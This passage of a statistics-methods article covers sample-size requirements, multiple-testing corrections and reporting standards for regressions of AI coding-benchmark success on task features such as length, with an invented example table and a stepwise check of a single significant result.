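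For a measured feature with a roughly normal distribution, the formula becomes s = 7.85/(log R)², where R is the odds ratio per standard deviation. Detecting an odds ratio of 1.5 then requires 48 successes.

These numbers are for a single test of one model. If a study tests 15 models and the result has to pass the strictest Holm threshold, an odds ratio of 2 requires 134 successes instead of 74. Detecting a difference between two models when one's odds ratio is twice the other's requires about 135 successes from each, assuming independent estimates. The researcher should base R on the smallest effect that would matter, not on a significant estimate from a small pilot study, which is probably too large.

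### Getting more successes from the design

Adding tasks of the same kind leaves the research question unchanged, but successes accumulate slowly. At a 5% success rate, going from 10 successes to 74 takes 1,280 more tasks. New tasks from a different source may also differ from the original ones in ways the regression doesn't measure.

A study needs fewer tasks if the tasks are easier. Detecting an odds ratio of 2 takes about 270 tasks when the model solves about half of them, compared with roughly 1,500 when it solves 5%. *Best Practice* (2026), from the international network of government AI evaluation bodies (NAAIMES), similarly warns that benchmarks that are too easy or too hard are not useful for comparing models.

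Using easier tasks produces more successes, but the slope then describes those tasks. It may not hold for hard ones if, as in METR's data, difficulty doesn't rise steadily with length. The researcher also has to make both the short and the long tasks easier. Adding only short tasks would produce more successes overall but no more on long tasks, and the number of successes on long tasks usually limits the slope's precision.

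A study could also replace pass or fail with a graded score, so that failed attempts provide information too. The study would then measure how close a program comes to being correct, which can give a different answer from pass or fail, since long programs might pass most of their tests but rarely all of them.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian method for graded results. Each attempt falls into a category, such as correct, partly correct or refused, and the researcher gives each category a weight. The method adds one imaginary result per category to every task, then uses simple formulas to calculate the average score and its uncertainty.

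Hariri and colleagues designed the method mainly for ranking models, and they ran up to 80 attempts per task. It estimates success rates poorly when there are few attempts. With pass/fail scoring, the method adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each task, so a task that failed on its only attempt gets an estimated success rate of 1/3. A model that solved 0 of 72 tasks, with one attempt at each, would get a rate of 33%, with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. The ranking is unaffected as long as all models make the same number of attempts.

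Using fewer predictors also helps. If length and difficulty have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for difficulty roughly doubles the successes needed to estimate the effect of length, because the variance of that estimate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.7²). Without the adjustment, however, the regression can predict which tasks a model will solve but can't show whether length itself matters.

### A minimum count, fixed in advance

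Some models will still have too few successes for a regression. Researchers can set a minimum number of successes, and there are two natural ways to choose it.

One is to ask when a significant result is possible at all. With two equal groups, Fisher's test needs at least six successes. The other is to ask how precise the estimate could be at best. Since the standard error is at least 2/√s, the interval can stay within a factor f of the estimate on either side only if

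s ≥ (3.92/log f)²

This gives 8 successes for a factor of 4, 13 for a factor of 3 and 32 for a factor of 2. For a strong model, the same minimum applies to failures.

A minimum success rate is a poor substitute for a minimum number of successes, because the number it requires depends on the size of the benchmark. Roberts and colleagues left out models that passed less than 1% of Codeforces tasks. A model could have nearly 67 successes, almost enough to detect an odds ratio of 2, and still be left out. On HumanEval, the same cutoff would leave out only models with one success or none.

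Researchers should set the minimum number of successes a model needs to be included before they see the results. Otherwise they could choose it to keep a model with an interesting slope or drop an awkward one. The minimum should apply to a model's total successes, not to its successes in each group. Requiring at least one success on long tasks would drop the models with the most extreme splits and make the effect of length look smaller among the models that remain.

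Because any minimum limits the conclusions to stronger models, the excluded models' success rates and counts still belong in the paper.

### A table that readers can check

The next table shows what a study could report for three models. The researchers decided in advance to test one feature, task length, and to fit a regression only to models with at least 13 successes and 13 failures.

| Invented study | Strong model | Weak model | Very weak model |
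|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (short, long) | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Successes (short, long) | 60, 40 | 11, 5 | 2, 0 |
| Success rate (Wilson 95% interval) | 50% (43% to 57%) | 8% (5% to 13%) | 1% (0.3% to 3.6%) |
| Method | Firth, profile interval | Firth, profile interval | no regression |
| Odds ratio, short against long (95% interval) | 2.23 (1.28 to 3.94) | 2.23 (0.81 to 6.94) | not estimated |
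| p-value (penalized likelihood ratio) | 0.005 | 0.12 | none |
| Tests run in the whole study | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Excluded, and why | no | no | yes, only 2 successes |

Only the strong model's result is significant, but the table also shows that the two estimated odds ratios are identical.

The row with successes at each level is the most important. From those counts and the numbers of tasks, a reader can recompute the odds ratio, use a different test or combine the study with others. For a measured feature, researchers can divide the tasks into three or four ranges and give the successes in each. With several features, a short table isn't enough, so they should publish a file with one row per attempt, giving the task, the features and the result.

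If the model attempted tasks more than once, the table needs one more row for the number of different tasks it solved at least once. The number of tests should include tests of features that the researchers tried and dropped.

### What published guidelines ask for

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed advice for this field. The 22 researchers wrote eight guidelines and a reporting checklist, which they last revised in June 2026. They distinguish requirements from recommendations.

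| Item | In the checklist of Baltes and colleagues? |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, configuration and date | yes, required |
| Justification of the benchmark and metric | yes, required |
| Repeated runs, with the spread of results | yes, recommended |
| Statistical tests and effect sizes when comparing models | yes, recommended |
| Types of failure and how common they are | yes, recommended |
| Successes at each level of a predictor | no |
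| Number of tests run | no |
| Models excluded from an analysis, and why | no |

The required items matter for regressions too, because the number of successes depends heavily on the model version and on how the researchers run it. The list of failures is especially useful for a strong model. If the model failed only four tasks, readers may learn more from a description of those four than from any regression slope.

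The checklist also recommends a power analysis, but only for choosing the number of *repetitions*. A researcher who follows it could run a weak model 20 times on each task and still have only three solved tasks to estimate the effect of length from. The items are probably missing because the guidelines are meant to cover many kinds of study, not regressions on task features in particular.

Baltes and colleagues ask for "appropriate inferential statistics" and suggest bootstrap comparisons among other methods. Arawjo criticises the bootstrap suggestion, having found in simulations that these comparisons were often inaccurate on small samples.

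Government guidance is less specific. NAAIMES tells evaluators that the number of tasks affects statistical power and that a power analysis can assess it, but the document doesn't cover how to interpret results. It builds on a US draft, on which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026. Arawjo says the draft asks for confidence intervals. Even reporting those would be an improvement, since a review Arawjo cites found statistics of any kind in only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers.

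### Checking a single significant model

Suppose a paper reports that task length predicts success for only one of 15 models, with an odds ratio of 4.4 and a p-value of 0.02. In this invented case, a reader could check the claim in the following order, starting with the problems that are quickest to find:

1. Find the successes and failures at each level of the predictor. Here the model solved 13 of 500 short tasks and 3 of 500 long ones. If either number of successes were zero, the printed odds ratio and Wald p-value would be meaningless. If the paper gives no counts, the log likelihood may still provide a lower limit on the total.
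2. Check whether the successes come from different tasks. If the 16 successes were repeated attempts at four tasks, the p-value would be far too small, and there would be little point in going on. Here they come from 16 tasks.
3. Recompute the p-value with an exact test, then move one success to the other group. Fisher's test also gives about 0.02, but with 12 successes on short tasks and 4 on long ones, the p-value would be above 0.05.
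4. Count the tests. With one test for each of 15 models, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0033 to pass the Holm correction, and this one isn't. The result could easily be a false positive.
5. Compare the model's odds ratio with the others'. Suppose the other 14 models have a pooled odds ratio of 1.6, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.1. The significant model is then only 1.5 standard errors away from them (p = 0.12). Length probably matters for most of the models, and the paper has little evidence that this one is special.
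6. Consider how large the effect could plausibly be. With only 16 successes, a significant estimate is likely to be too large, and the true odds ratio for this model is probably much closer to 1.6.
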